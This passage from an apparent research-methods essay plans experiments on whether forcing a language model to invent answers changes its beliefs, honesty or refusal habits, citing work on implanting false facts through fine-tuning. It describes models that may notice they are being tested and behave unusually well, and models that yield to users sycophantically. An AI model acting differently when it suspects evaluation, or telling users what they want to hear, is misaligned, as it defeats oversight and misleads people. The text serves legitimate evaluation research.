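The training questions can show whether a copy of the model has learned particular invented answers. To find out whether it has learned a habit of inventing answers, researchers need to test the copy on a random set of similar questions that they kept out of training, and on facts the model knew at baseline.

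Reinforcement learning needs its own version of the test because each copy of the model writes its own answers, so researchers can't hold the guesses constant. They could reward one copy only for correct answers and another for correct answers with partial credit for declining. This is closer to what developers do, but a difference between the copies could come from the guesses, the refusals or the reward.

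*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) compares pairs of fine-tuned models on how often they reply "I don't know", how confident they say they are, and how often they change an answer after pushback. These measurements would suit this arm. In one comparison, the paired models' rates of changing answers differed by 19 to 23 points across three training runs of Llama-3.1, but by only about 1 point in Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4, so a test on one model could easily mislead.

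The same work also compares how often the two models reply "I don't know" to questions that both answer correctly when that reply isn't an option. Lost knowledge can't easily explain a difference on those questions, so this is a good way to isolate willingness to answer.

### Changed belief or changed output

If the model still says that the caller was frustrated, we can't tell from its words alone whether it represents this as true or is just staying consistent with the conversation. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, warn against assuming that a model's beliefs in one context carry over to another. When they told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. When they instead gave it fictional scenarios from MASK, the honesty benchmark, it nearly always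 identified itself as Gemini again once told to stop role-playing. They think the first prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case it was wrong rather than dishonest.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) offers a more systematic approach. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, either through a prompt or by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented documents. They then tested whether the model used the false fact in related tasks, whether it kept to it when challenged, and whether its internal states represented it as true. When prompted, the model often used the false fact in tasks but dropped it when challenged, and its internal states still represented it differently from real knowledge. False facts taught through fine-tuning often passed all three tests, unless they contradicted basic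 knowledge of the world.

To test the invented mood, researchers could ask the model to draft a follow-up message to the caller, leaving the caller's mood out of the request. If the message apologizes for the caller's frustration, the model is using its invention. That alone would be weak evidence of belief, since Slocum's prompted models did much the same. A user could then question both the mood and a true detail from the same ticket, because a model may back down just to please the user. If the model abandons the invention far more readily than the true detail, it probably never treated the two alike.

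Probes can add evidence if researchers train them on other questions and compare them with a classifier that sees only the text. Even then, belief may not be all or nothing. One of Slocum's models used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It is safest to report which tests an invented claim passed, and to call it a "belief" only if it passed all of them.

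### Suspicion of being tested

If a prompt looks like a test, a model may behave unusually well or respond as if the exchange were a game. Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for the likely job of the person who wrote a prompt. For many MASK prompts, it answered that the person was a researcher in AI safety or machine learning, which it seldom did for prompts from real applications.

A demand to answer, followed by sudden permission to decline, may well look like an experiment. An ordinary form with a compulsory field is less conspicuous, and a second form can then permit declining by including "unknown" among its options. Researchers can also ask the model, in a separate copy of each conversation, how likely the conversation is to come from real use. If its estimates are lower for the forced condition than for the free one, its response to signs of a test could account for part of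 the carry-over, and researchers should check whether the effect holds in the conversations rated more likely to be real.

### Counting questions rather than replies

Running 200 questions 50 times each yields 10,000 replies, but replies to the same question tend to resemble one another. If the correlation within a question is ρ and each question has m replies, the effective number of independent replies is roughly

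N / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

With ρ = 0.3, the 10,000 replies carry about as much information as 640 independent replies, so adding questions helps much more than adding repetitions. To allow for the correlation between replies to the same question, Dutta and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing whole questions at random, with all their replies. *Written Once, Read Differently* draws whole subjects, such as chess, in the same way.

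Suppose the carry-over, calculated separately for each question, has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. With 400 questions, the standard error is 40/√400 = 2 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 4 points either way. That is precise enough to detect the 15-point carry-over in the example, but barely enough to detect one of 5 points.

Researchers should also run all conditions in the same period with the same settings. When Dutta and colleagues corrected their procedure and retested Llama 3.2 3B on the same 46 saved conversations, the number of right answers rose from 7 to 16. A difference like that could be mistaken for an effect of pressure if the control came from an earlier run.

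### What each result would mean

The table applies to each route separately, because pressure might have no effect after filler turns but a large one after training. Besides the rival predictions, it includes sycophancy and loss of self-knowledge, which could accompany any kind of carry-over.

| Prediction | Results that would support it |
|---|---|
| No carry-over | Differences from the free condition close to zero on all questions, with intervals narrow enough to rule out an effect of about 5 points |
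| Lower threshold for answering | Fewer refusals on unrelated hard questions, with the same Brier score and AUROC when the model has to answer everything; the model admits to guessing when asked |
| Changed belief | Carry-over on the target and related questions only; the model cites evidence that never existed and defends the invention about as firmly as a true detail |
| General shift towards dishonesty | Confident falsehoods about facts the model knew at baseline, while probes still separate true from false |
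| Loss of self-knowledge | Lower AUROC on unrelated questions, and probes that separate right answers from wrong ones less well than before |
| More sycophancy | More yielding on unrelated questions when the user disagrees, beyond the changes that follow a neutral message |

The remaining conditions help explain any carry-over. If the user's answer has as much lasting effect as the forced one, the cause is the falsehood in the text, and it matters little whether the model or the user wrote it. If the labelled guess leaves no carry-over, form designers could prevent much of the harm by adding a box that says "this is a guess".
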